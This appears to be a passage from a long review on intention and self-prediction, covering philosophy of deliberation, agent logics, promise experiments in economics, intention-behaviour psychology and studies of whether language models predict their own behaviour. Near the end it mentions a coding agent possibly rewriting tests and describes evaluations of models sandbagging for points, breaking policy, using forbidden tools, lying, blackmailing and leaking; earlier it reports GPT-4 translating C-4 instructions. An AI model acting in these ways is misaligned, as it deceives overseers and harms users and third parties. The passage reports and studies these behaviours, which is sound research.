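Sam, another neighbour, goes to the shop 90 per cent of the time whatever he says. For him, *f*(*p*) is always 0.9, so the only accurate announcement is 90 per cent. If he and Ola have both said "I will go" every Sunday, their records look the same. To tell them apart, Tom would have to hear them say "I won't" for a reason unrelated to whether they would go, such as a coin toss. Otherwise, a bad cold might explain both why Ola says "I won't" and why she stays at home.

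Suppose Tom starts paying his neighbours to say "I will". Ola says it more often and so makes more trips, while Sam makes as many as before. If Tom pays Sam to say "I won't" instead, the accuracy of Sam's statements drops from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, because he still goes to the shop as often as before.

Now suppose rain lowers everyone's chance of going by 15 percentage points, or to zero if it was below 15. Sam's chance falls to 75 per cent, and he can make his announcement accurate by changing it to 75. Ola's chance is also 75 per cent if she keeps announcing 90. But if she lowers her announcement to 75 to be accurate, her chance falls to about 68, and if she then announces 68, it falls to about 62. The only accurate announcement left is zero, so the rain that lowers Sam's chance by 15 points could keep Ola at home altogether if she insisted on being accurate.

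Someone who has decided to go can respond to the rain by taking an umbrella or by deciding that the eggs aren't worth getting wet for. Either way, she is thinking about the trip, not about how to keep her forecast correct.

### Whether someone can bet on her own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether Nadia can assign a probability to going to the shop while she is still deciding whether to go. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think she can't, or at least not a probability that serves any purpose. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim. On the weak version, people don't assign a probability of zero or one to any of the options they are choosing among. On the strong version, they assign those options no probabilities at all.

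The main argument for the strong version starts from the idea that the bets people accept show their probabilities. If Nadia considers £90 a fair price for a bet that pays £200 if it rains, her probability for rain is 90/200, or 45 per cent.

Spohn argues that we can't infer a person's probabilities from her bets when she bets on her own choice. Suppose, to adapt Rabinowicz's figures, that she would rather stay at home and would go to the shop only for a gain of more than £4. A bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she goes would gain her £5, so she should take it and go. A bet that costs £4 and pays £6 would gain her only £2, so she should refuse it. Yet the odds are the same, since both bets cost two-thirds of the prize. It seems that her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't reveal a probability.

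Rabinowicz replies that taking a bet on an action is not the same as deciding to perform it. If Nadia isn't sure she would go once she had taken the £10 bet, she may sensibly refuse it, because she could lose £10. Spohn's argument therefore works only if she is certain of what she would choose, and even the weak version of the claim rules out that certainty.

Another version of the argument avoids this assumption. On this version, merely offering Nadia the bet makes her more likely to go, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure. But a bet on whether she will go next Sunday would have the same effect, so the argument would also count against predicting one's own later choices, which Levi thinks people can do. Rabinowicz considers a case where she forgets the bet as soon as she has made it. This solves the problem for next Sunday, but if she chooses whether to go at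 the moment she bets, she has no time to forget.

Levi treats the choice and the bet as one decision. Nadia can go or stay, and either take or refuse a bet, which gives her four options. If she prefers going, she loses nothing by paying £100 for a bet that pays £100 if she goes, because she can get her money back by going. If the price she will pay shows how probable she thinks it is that she will go, she is certain that she will. By the weak version of the claim, staying at home is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so the only available options would be the rational ones, and rules for choosing rationally would never exclude any of them.

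In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) avoids this result by denying that people should have betting rates for their options that also represent how probable they think each option is. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation if they play no part in working out which option is best, but he doesn't claim that having them would be incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but wouldn't want to accelerate unless he were sure he would swerve. Similarly, Nadia may be happy to bet and go, but unwilling to bet if she has any doubt about going. Levi answers that if she considers the bet on its own, as if the trip were not under her control, she is no longer deliberating about the trip. This is a fair answer if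 her degree of confidence has to show in her bets, but someone who denies this has little reason to accept the strong version.

James Joyce, another decision theorist, agrees that beliefs about what one will choose don't justify the choice, but thinks they help bring it about. He takes these beliefs to be self-fulfilling, so he sees nothing paradoxical in Nadia having them while she decides. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He tries to rebut the main arguments for Levi's claim and suggests several uses for probabilities about one's own choices. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think that the claim has a valid core and that some of the disagreement comes from how people use words such as "credence", meaning a degree of belief.

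White identifies a core claim that is easier to accept, which is that the probability that Nadia will choose to go gives her no reason to go or to stay. If she is free to choose, she can overturn the prediction. Ola's case supports this, because she can know all her probabilities and still have to decide whether she wants eggs.

### When a prediction about oneself should guide a choice

The betting argument covers only the choice a person is making now. White gives the example of someone who would like to ring her mother on Mother's Day, but knows that once they are talking she will probably say something cruel. Ringing and being kind would be best, but not ringing is better than ringing and being cruel, so she should probably not ring. She decides whether to ring now by predicting what she will choose to say later.

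A person can also misuse such predictions. White describes a friend who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but insists that he is only predicting. He seems to be avoiding a decision that is his to make.

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) discusses another of White's characters, Pierre, who has learned a friend's embarrassing secret. Pierre expects to let it slip sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress the popular crowd. His reasoning would be easier to defend if he told it now to avoid blurting it out when it would do much more damage. White explains the difference with a rule against opportunism, under which people may not use their expected wrongdoing to get benefits that a better person would have to give up. Hieronymi finds the fault in Pierre's reasons for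 telling the secret, which are the same kind of reasons that Pierre himself thinks would be bad ones for telling it later.

Hieronymi also argues that people can be certain of what they will decide and still have to decide it. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and convince you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. Your prediction won't get you walking. To walk intentionally, you also have to decide to walk, and you will decide for reasons such as the sunshine, not because of the evidence about the chip.

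Your best friend might be certain that you will adopt a child. You trust her judgement and become certain too, although you can't yet see the reasons for adopting as clearly as she expects you will. As you work through those reasons, you may become more impressed by how well she knows you. Her prediction is accurate, but believing it didn't settle the question of whether to adopt.

This case counts against the weak version of Levi's claim. He could say that someone who is certain she will adopt has nothing to choose between, because she no longer regards not adopting as a serious possibility. But she still has a decision to make, because she won't adopt unless she decides to. Hieronymi contrasts her with someone whose genetic condition gives him a 30 per cent chance of a terminal illness, whatever he does. He doesn't know whether he will get ill, but he has no decision to make about it. Someone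 has a decision to make when the outcome depends on what she decides, and it can depend on that even if everyone knows what she will decide.

A prediction of failure is more awkward for someone who has decided to do something difficult. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler return to Marušić's marathon runner, who now has an 80 per cent chance of running if she gets a place. They think that if she treats that figure as a forecast, she is committed to saying "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't", which is incoherent. Hájek objects that a bookmaker does nothing wrong by relying on such figures. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova answers that the bookmaker is asking only what will happen, while the runner is asking what to do. Vavova thinks the runner may have these probabilities while deliberating, but that deliberating changes what she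 should do with them. For example, she can learn from her record that she needs a training partner.

In *Hope*, Rioux denies that the runner has to predict success at all. Her character Betsy has a bad record with exercise but has decided to run a marathon. She tries different training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach. She says she isn't confident that she will manage it and doesn't believe that she will fail, but hopes to run. It would be strange to tell Betsy that she hasn't really decided. If that is right, someone can settle whether to do something without settling whether they will do it. The sleepwalker, meanwhile, can confidently predict an action without having decided on it.

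### Defining intention in a logic

Computer scientists who design artificial agents have had to say what an intention is in a form precise enough for a logic. The best-known attempt to define it is Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), which builds on Bratman's work. Applied to Nadia, it first defines a persistent goal, for example that the flat have eggs:

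1. She has the goal that the flat will have eggs.
2. She believes that it doesn't have any yet.
3. She will keep this goal at least until she believes that the flat has eggs or that it never will.

She intends to go to the shop if she has a persistent goal of going there and of believing, just beforehand, that she is about to go. The belief requirement means she can't satisfy the intention by accident. In a more flexible version, she can also drop the goal if she stops believing that some further condition holds, such as that guests are coming.

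This is a real reduction in the sense that Cohen and Levesque define intention using only beliefs, goals and the order of events. But having a goal, in their sense, takes more than wanting something. A person must have chosen among the futures they believe possible, and their goals are whatever holds in all the chosen futures. Goals must therefore be compatible, so Bratman's conflicting wishes for today, basketball and a finished paper, couldn't both be goals. Having a goal already includes much of what separates intending from wanting.

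The requirement to keep the goal causes a different problem. Suppose Nadia decides at nine to go to the shop and gives up at noon out of laziness, while she still believes the trip is possible and the guests are coming. She did not keep the goal, so the definition implies that she had no intention at nine. It would be more natural to say that she had one and abandoned it. The definition makes her intention depend on what she does afterwards, and it leaves out that she *should* have kept the goal. Cohen and Levesque reduce intention to choice and persistence rather than to desire and expectation.

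Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's 1991 logic of belief, desire and intention treats intention as a basic notion. Each of the three attitudes has its own set of possible futures, and further rules relate the attitudes to one another. This lets a designer choose how stubborn an agent should be. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, while a single-minded one also gives up if it believes success is impossible. Rao and Georgeff can therefore describe an agent that intends something at nine and drops the intention at noon. But they don't explain what intending consists in, and giving intention its own symbol in a logic doesn't show that intention can't be defined.

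### Defining intention by its causes

Both of these logics are hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has written its beliefs and goals into it as separate items. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intention by what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some alternative action would make that action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

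The full definition compares the rule of action that the agent follows, π, with an alternative, π′. The outcomes *Y* belong to the agent's reason for following π if

*E*(utility of π) ≤ *E*(utility of π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π),

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this condition. *E* stands for the expected value, worked out from the agent's own picture of what causes what. The ban on larger sets than necessary excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues also restrict the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent means to bring the outcomes about.

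This definition gives a plausible answer about the man who pumps poisoned water for his wages and would welcome the deaths. Suppose his wages are worth 10 to him, the deaths 2, and the effort of pumping −3. Pumping is then worth 9 and stopping is worth nothing. If he were sure of his wages anyway, stopping would be worth 10 and he would stop, so he intends to earn them. If only the deaths were guaranteed, stopping would be worth 2 and he would keep pumping. Since guaranteeing his wages is enough to make him stop, the deaths aren't part of his reason for pumping, and he doesn't intend them. If he valued the deaths at 5, pumping would be worth 12, so he would keep pumping even if his wages were guaranteed, and the definition would count the deaths as intended too.

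This explanation relies only on preferences and beliefs about causes, so it is also a kind of reduction. It is closer to Sinhababu's desire-belief account than to the conjunction analysis, because it doesn't require the agent to expect success.

Ward and colleagues offer a second version for when nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however the situation changes, and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

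One of their examples is a program that other researchers trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Anyone could have predicted that the program would get the coin on those levels. When the researchers put the coin in front of the program instead, it kept heading for the end of the level. By the observer's test, getting the coin had not been its reason for going to the end.

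Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention. In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

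A third exchange shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise the topic, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, which was all it was meant to do.

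These are single demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet their assumptions about agents. Their definition also concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future, so GPT-4 could pass the test in every exchange without being settled on anything it will do tomorrow.

### Commitment as a prediction that holds across many conditions

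Someone who thinks that intentions are only expectations can accept the difference between Ola and Sam, and reply that a commitment is a better kind of prediction. On this view, saying that Nadia is committed to going means predicting that she will go even if it rains, she feels tired or the car won't start, but not if the shop closes or Tom brings eggs. The sleepwalker's "I will go" and Ola's both hold in fewer circumstances.

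*A static theory of promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) similarly describes a commitment as an intention that persists until the agent achieves it or overruling considerations arise. If you like a gadget in a shop window but lose interest when you see the price, you weren't committed to buying it. If the price is good but the shop is closed, you may be committed and go back another day. The paper also applies "promise" to devices. The coloured bands on a resistor "promise" a resistance of 500 ohms, to within 5 per cent, and an engineer can rely on this without asking whether the resistor thinks.

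The resistor shows that a prediction can hold across a wide range of conditions without any commitment in Bratman's sense. A sleepwalker who went to the shop in all weathers, whether or not the flat had eggs, could be just as reliable. The defender therefore has to specify that Nadia keeps going when she is merely tempted to stop and gives up when she has a good reason. With that addition, the predictions describe fairly well what committed people do, and they are close to Bratman's own description of such people's dispositions.

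This still doesn't show that Nadia's commitment is a prediction. Tom knows her well and could believe every prediction on the list without being committed to her going to the shop. At most, her commitment is whatever makes the predictions true. The defender could accept this and say that her commitment is only a disposition, but that gives up the claim that it consists in expecting something.

A correct list of predictions would also include conditions that don't belong in the commitment. A careful forecaster would mention that Marušić and Schwenkler's runner may fail to run because she injures her ankle or because she wants to sleep in. Her decision can be conditional on her ankle, because an injury gives her a reason not to run, but it can't be conditional on her still wanting to run on the day, or she would only have decided to see how she felt. Betsy's commitment is even further from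 a confident forecast, since nobody who knew her record would predict that she would run in most conditions.

The reply also doesn't help a person who is still choosing. Suppose Ola could make herself the sort of neighbour who goes to the shop in all weathers, or the sort who never goes. Whichever she chose, the matching prediction would be accurate and hold across many conditions, so she would still need some other reason to choose between them.

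The right set of predictions may be enough, though, for someone else who has to rely on Nadia. If Tom knows that she will go in the rain and when she is tired, he can plan breakfast without a theory of commitment. Similarly, the user of the coding agent wants to know whether it will leave the tests alone when the honest repair is hard, the deadline is close and its earlier statement is no longer in its input. She can learn little about that from a record of 90 per cent on easy repairs.

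## Experiments on people: promises, intentions and self-predictions

A promise usually raises an expectation too, so nobody can tell from Nadia's trips alone whether she goes to avoid disappointing Tom or because she gave him her word. Economists have tried to separate the two motives in games for small sums of money. Psychologists have mostly studied intentions that involve no promise, comparing what people say they intend or expect to do with what they then do.

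### A trust game with messages

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had anonymous pairs of students in California play a game once. Player A chooses Out, which gives both players $5, or In, which gives player B a choice. B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10, and gives A $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. If A gets nothing, A therefore can't tell whether B rolled.

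B's rolled more often when they could first write to A. Without messages, 20 of 45 rolled (44 per cent), and with messages from B, 28 of 42 did (67 per cent). In a version where Out was worth $7 to each player, the share rose from 25 to 49 per cent. Messages from A to B had no such effect. If both players cared only about money, B would keep the $14, and A would foresee this and choose Out. A message from B shouldn't change that, because it is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send and not binding.

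In the two versions where B could write, 79 per cent of the B's who promised to roll did roll, compared with 33 per cent of those who wrote something else or nothing. One B who broke the promise had written "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word". Students who already meant to roll may have been more likely to promise, so the difference between the two groups doesn't show that promising made people roll. The comparison between games with and without messages is better evidence, because the students didn't choose which version they played.

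Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks that A expects 10τ dollars, and keeping the money disappoints A by that amount. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10.

Suppose γ is 0.5. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at 60 per cent, keeping the money is worth 11 to him after subtracting guilt, so he keeps it. If B knows his promise has raised A's estimate to 90 per cent, keeping the money is worth only 9.5 to him, so he rolls.

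After the students had chosen, the experimenters paid B's for accurately guessing what the A's who chose In had expected. In every version, B's who rolled gave higher guesses. In the $5 game with messages from B, for example, they guessed 73 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for B's who didn't roll. This fits the theory, but Charness and Dufwenberg admit that the choice may have shaped the guess. A student who has decided to roll may assume that most people would, and that A's expect it.

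They also considered whether people simply dislike lying. If so, B's who could write messages should have rolled more often than B's who could only receive them, even when their guesses were the same. They found no such difference. But this test used only 88 B's, and many of those who could write made no promise, so it could easily have missed a moderate dislike of lying.

A replication, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, used a double-blind procedure to check whether students had kept their promises because the experimenters were watching. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free-form messages with a single ready-made promise that B could send or withhold. Students then behaved much as they had when no messages were allowed, so the words of a promise aren't enough to produce the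 effect. A ready-made sentence may raise expectations less than a personal note does, or people may feel less bound by it.

### A promise made by somebody else

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, varied who had made the promise while keeping the other player's expectation roughly the same. 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The two students first exchanged short messages. The computer then made one of them the chooser, who could keep €14 or roll the die, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. Since neither student knew who would be the chooser when they wrote their messages, most pairs exchanged promises to roll.

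Before the decision, half the choosers got a new partner from another pair. These choosers learned about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners were not told. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not the current chooser had made that promise.

Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time if they kept their partner, and 54 per cent of the time if they were given a new partner who had received somebody else's promise. Yet they thought that the two kinds of partner expected a roll about equally, with average estimates of 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the new partner had received no promise, the estimate fell clearly, to 0.62, but choosers still rolled 52 per cent of the time, almost as often as they did for new partners who had received one.

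The new partner is in much the same position as the neighbour who overhears Nadia's promise to Tom, and choosers seem to have treated her that way. Vanberg allows that guilt may still motivate people, but on his account they feel guilty about breaking their word, whereas guilt aversion in the earlier sense requires guilt about disappointing an expectation.

Kindness towards an acquaintance doesn't seem to explain the result, since choosers who had made no promise rolled about as often for the partner they had chatted with (52 per cent) as for a new one (54 to 56 per cent). A better objection is that choosers who kept their partner had usually received a promise from that partner as well. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, argue that the experiment was therefore about informal agreements, not one-sided promises. A chooser who rolls may be returning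 a favour as well as keeping her word. To separate these motives, they put the partner switch into the original trust game, where only B writes. A's still trusted one-sided promises, choosing In 76 per cent of the time after a promise and 49 per cent of the time otherwise.

### Changing the expectation and keeping the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, point out that switching partners breaks the link between the promise and the expectation. Nadia might care a great deal about expectations she raised herself but very little about those raised by somebody else. Scanlon's theory of promising also concerns only expectations that the promisor deliberately created. So the partner switch is evidence against a general aversion to disappointing people, but it doesn't test this narrower motive.

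Their own experiment, with 280 students in Los Angeles, kept each promisor paired with the same promisee. One student wrote a message to another, who could then opt out, leaving them with $2 each, or stay in. If the second student stayed in, both learned whether a "reliable" or an "unreliable" random device would decide if the first could pay him anything. The chance that she could pay was five in six with the reliable device and one in six with the unreliable one. If she could, she chose how much of her $14 to give up, from nothing to $4, and he received three times that amount. The device changed how much he could expect to receive, but she had already made her promise when they learned which device it was.

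If they were able to pay, students who had promised to do so gave their partners an average of $7.08 under the reliable device and $6.48 under the unreliable one. Among students who had sent other messages or none, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people are averse to disappointing expectations that their own promises support, which they call conditional guilt aversion.

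The difference is statistically reliable but small, at 60 cents out of a possible $12. The evidence that it depends on a promise is weaker. The device had a larger effect after promises than after other messages, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The students also chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been people who respond to expectations anyway. Each student answered for both devices, which may have encouraged some to make their answers differ.

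### Changing both at once

Dufwenberg, who had helped propose the guilt explanation, later tested both motives with Di Bartolomeo and other colleagues. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), they repeated the partner-switching game with 192 students in Rome, but told them that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 per cent. A partner who has received a promise should expect less if she will probably face a stranger, and the partners' guesses confirmed this. The results for choosers who had promised to roll were as follows.

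| Chance of a switch | Chooser's estimate of her first partner's expectation (0 to 1) | Rolled for the partner she had promised | Rolled for a new partner who had someone else's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 51% | 47% |
| 75% | 0.66 | 58% | 28% |

In the first row, the third column is slightly lower, though not significantly. It should be higher if expectations made people keep their own promises. The evidence that people keep promises because they gave their word is also mixed. Choosers favoured the person they had promised by a wide margin when a switch was likely, but hardly at all when it was unlikely. Higher expectations seem to have made choosers more willing to honour a stranger's promise, which is nearly the reverse of what Ederer and Stremitzer found. That result rests on only 47 decisions in the smaller group, and the experimenters didn't ask choosers what they thought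 their new partners expected, but assumed it.

The failure to find an effect of expectations on people's own promises is weaker evidence against such an effect than it appears. The two percentages in the third column are based on 214 and 72 decisions, so the difference between them has a standard error of about seven points. The 60-cent effect in Los Angeles was five per cent of the full payment, and an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in Rome.

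The experiments therefore differ partly in the size of the effects they found and partly in which expectations they changed. In *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) asked people about imagined situations. Participants felt bound by a promise whether or not the other person expected them to keep it. They also cared about the other person's expectations, and cared more if a promise had created them. This is plausible, but answers about imagined situations are weaker evidence of people's motives than choices that cost them money. On the evidence so far, giving one's word has an effect that expectations don't explain, while the effect of expectations on promise-keeping is smaller and harder to reproduce.

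### Why motives don't decide what a promise is

Even if everyone who kept a promise did so only to avoid disappointing someone, that wouldn't show that the obligation consisted in an expectation. Most people might repay their debts because they fear the bailiffs, but the debt doesn't consist in that fear. Equally, if people cared only about keeping their word, Scanlon could say that they had learned the rule against disappointing invited expectations so well that they no longer thought about the reason for it. The 27 per cent of choosers in Jena who broke their promises to their original partners had still made promises.

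The experiments bear on factual claims within the theories. Scanlon's account requires promises to raise expectations, and they do. In the original trust game, A's who received a promise put the chance of a roll at 64 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent for the others. Philosophers who think that promises create obligations to particular people can point out that choosers in Jena favoured the person they had promised, though this shows only that people behave as if they owed that person something.

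None of the trust and partner-switching experiments tested whether promising does more than declaring an intention. Owens draws this contrast when he asks why a friend who firmly announces that he is coming, but declines to promise, has no duty to come. The researchers who coded the messages in these games counted a plain statement such as "I will choose roll" as a promise, so their results can't show whether the two differ. An experimenter could test this by asking some players to add that they weren't promising, provided that their partners' expectations stayed just as high.

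### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists collected much of their evidence about intentions to test Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, an intention is the immediate cause of what a person does, and it depends on how she evaluates the action, what she thinks other people want her to do, and how much control she thinks she has. Researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I intend to exercise three times next week", and later ask or observe what they did. In a 2001 review of 185 studies, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found that the theory accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

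Such a correlation doesn't show that intentions cause actions. Someone who has exercised every week for years will both intend to exercise and do it, and habit could explain both. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore combined results only from experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, 47 tests in all. On average, the experiments changed intentions by a *d* of 0.66 and behaviour by a *d* of 0.36, where *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

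A fairly large change in intention was followed by a smaller change in behaviour. Even 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, since a programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how, or give them a place to do it. The effect was weaker where people had little control over the behaviour, and where circumstances favoured habits. A 2012 meta-analysis of experiments on physical activity, by Ryan Rhodes and Lira-Ann Dickau, found a *d* of 0.45 for intention but only 0.15 for behaviour. In 2023, Katharina Feil and colleagues pooled studies of physical activity and estimated that about 48 per cent of people who intended to be active did not follow through.

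The questionnaires can't distinguish people who gave up an intention from people who never had one. The gap they measure includes both, so it doesn't show that nearly half of all intentions fail. A person who ticks "agree" beside a statement about exercise may be expressing a wish, or giving the answer she thinks she ought to give, without having decided anything.

### "I intend to" and "I expect that I will"

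In 1985, Paul Warshaw and Fred Davis argued that psychologists had been confusing behavioural intention, which is a person's conscious plan to do something, with behavioural expectation, which is how likely she thinks she is to do it. A smoker may firmly plan to give up this month and still put her chance of success at one in three, because her last two attempts failed.

Warshaw and Davis thought that expectations should usually predict behaviour better than intentions, because people can allow for things their plans leave out, such as bad habits, lack of ability, obstacles and the likelihood that they will change their minds. The advantage should be greatest for results that are only partly up to the person, such as losing weight or getting a good mark. If Nadia only has to decide whether to ring her mother this evening, what she intends and what she expects should be much the same.

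Their own study of students supported the claim that expectations predict behaviour better than intentions do. A 1988 meta-analysis by Blair Sheppard, Jon Hartwick and Warshaw found average correlations with behaviour of 0.57 for expectations and 0.49 for intentions. The difference is modest, and because the two averages come from separate studies, some of it may reflect which behaviours each group of researchers asked about.

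The smoker says that she intends to stop and that she probably won't, which is also awkward for cognitivism. Marušić and Schwenkler could reply, as they do about the marathon runner, that she shouldn't treat her own odds as a forecast. But a forecast is more useful than a statement of intention if her doctor is deciding whether to book a follow-up appointment.

### When asking for a prediction changes the act

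Predicting one's own behaviour can also alter it. In 1980, Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which a caller asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. Almost half said they would. A few days later, a different caller asked them to do it, and 31 per cent agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction.

Sherman called such errors of prediction self-erasing. The 4 per cent shows roughly how people would have behaved without being asked to predict, so the predictions were far too generous. But making the predictions brought people's behaviour much closer to what they had said. Predictions of refusal had a similar effect. When callers asked people whether they would sing the national anthem over the telephone, many predicted that they would refuse, and they then refused more often than people who hadn't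 made a prediction.

Later studies suggest that the effect is usually much smaller than in the charity experiment. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of asking people about their intentions or future behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.24 on a scale similar to *d*. The year before, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues had reviewed randomised trials of health behaviour and estimated the effect at 0.09. They warned that weak methods and unpublished negative results might have inflated even that estimate.

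The case of Ola, the neighbour whose statements influence her trips, therefore exaggerates something that happens to real people. The change in behaviour doesn't show how the question affected them. Some people may have decided to collect for the charity when the first caller rang, and then carried out that intention. Others may have only guessed that they would, and then found it embarrassing to refuse the second caller. To tell them apart, a researcher could give both groups a good new reason not to collect that day, such as that a neighbour has already covered the street. People who had decided to help the charity might offer to collect somewhere else, while people who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would be glad of the excuse.

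## Experiments on language models: whether self-reports predict behaviour

Asking a coding agent whether it would rewrite the tests takes a few seconds, while watching it carry out a thousand repairs is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore studied how far a model's description of its behaviour can replace a record of that behaviour. Language models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can ask a question and then observe the model's behaviour in a new session that contains no trace of it, whereas a person would remember the question.

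### Predicting one's own next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about what they would write. In one example, a model is given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of its own continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions ask whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The model must answer without writing out its reasoning. In a separate session, the experimenters give it the prompt alone and check whether its response matches the prediction.

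Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on kinds of prompt that the training hadn't included.

The examples alone might explain this, since any model trained on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers would learn something about its habits. Binder and colleagues therefore trained other models on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour, with 49.4 per cent accuracy against Llama's 36.6. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

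After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. This training contained no questions about GPT-4o's behaviour, yet its predictions then matched its new behaviour more often (35 per cent) than its old behaviour (22 per cent). The researchers conclude that some models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

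Another explanation relies only on how similar models are to each other. Suppose that when Llama is asked about its hypothetical answer to a prompt, it starts working out an answer and takes the second letter of that. It will be right about itself and about any other model that responds to prompts in much the same way, but often wrong about the rest. Llama would then beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama because Llama is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is.

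Binder and colleagues suggest much the same mechanism, which they call self-simulation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the objection some support. In its experiments, models learned to explain their own internal workings better than other models could, even more capable ones. But the more similar two models were, the better one could explain the other.

Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access depends partly on the definition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that it does, because the simulated answer can't be recovered from the prompt, but separates this from the question of whether a model monitors the process that produces its answers. A near-copy of Llama could simulate Llama's answers almost as well as Llama could, without access to what happens inside Llama.

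Self-simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. A model may be able to work out a word or two before it replies, but not a whole film review, and the trained models failed to predict whether a review they wrote would be favourable or how long a response would be. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give way when a user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to users than the second letter of a model's next word. Llama predicted its own behaviour on this task with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

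Later tests for privileged access have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge how much randomness the software had used to produce a piece of their own text. The models did no better than chance, or than other models judging the same text. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a similar failure in which a model's stated judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

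*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than outside models' explanations do. But the outside models came from different families, so explanations from a more similar model might have helped just as much.

### Predicting where a model will misbehave

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine tests to ask about behaviour that matters more in practice. Three use exam questions to measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it drops a correct answer when the user disagrees, and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Two use a simulated airline help desk to measure whether the model breaks company policy or passes the customer to a human. The others cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans, using forbidden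 tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and scenarios in which a model can commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die.

The tests covered six small and medium-sized models and three of the most capable available, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each of these three ran with and without written reasoning, making twelve entries in all.

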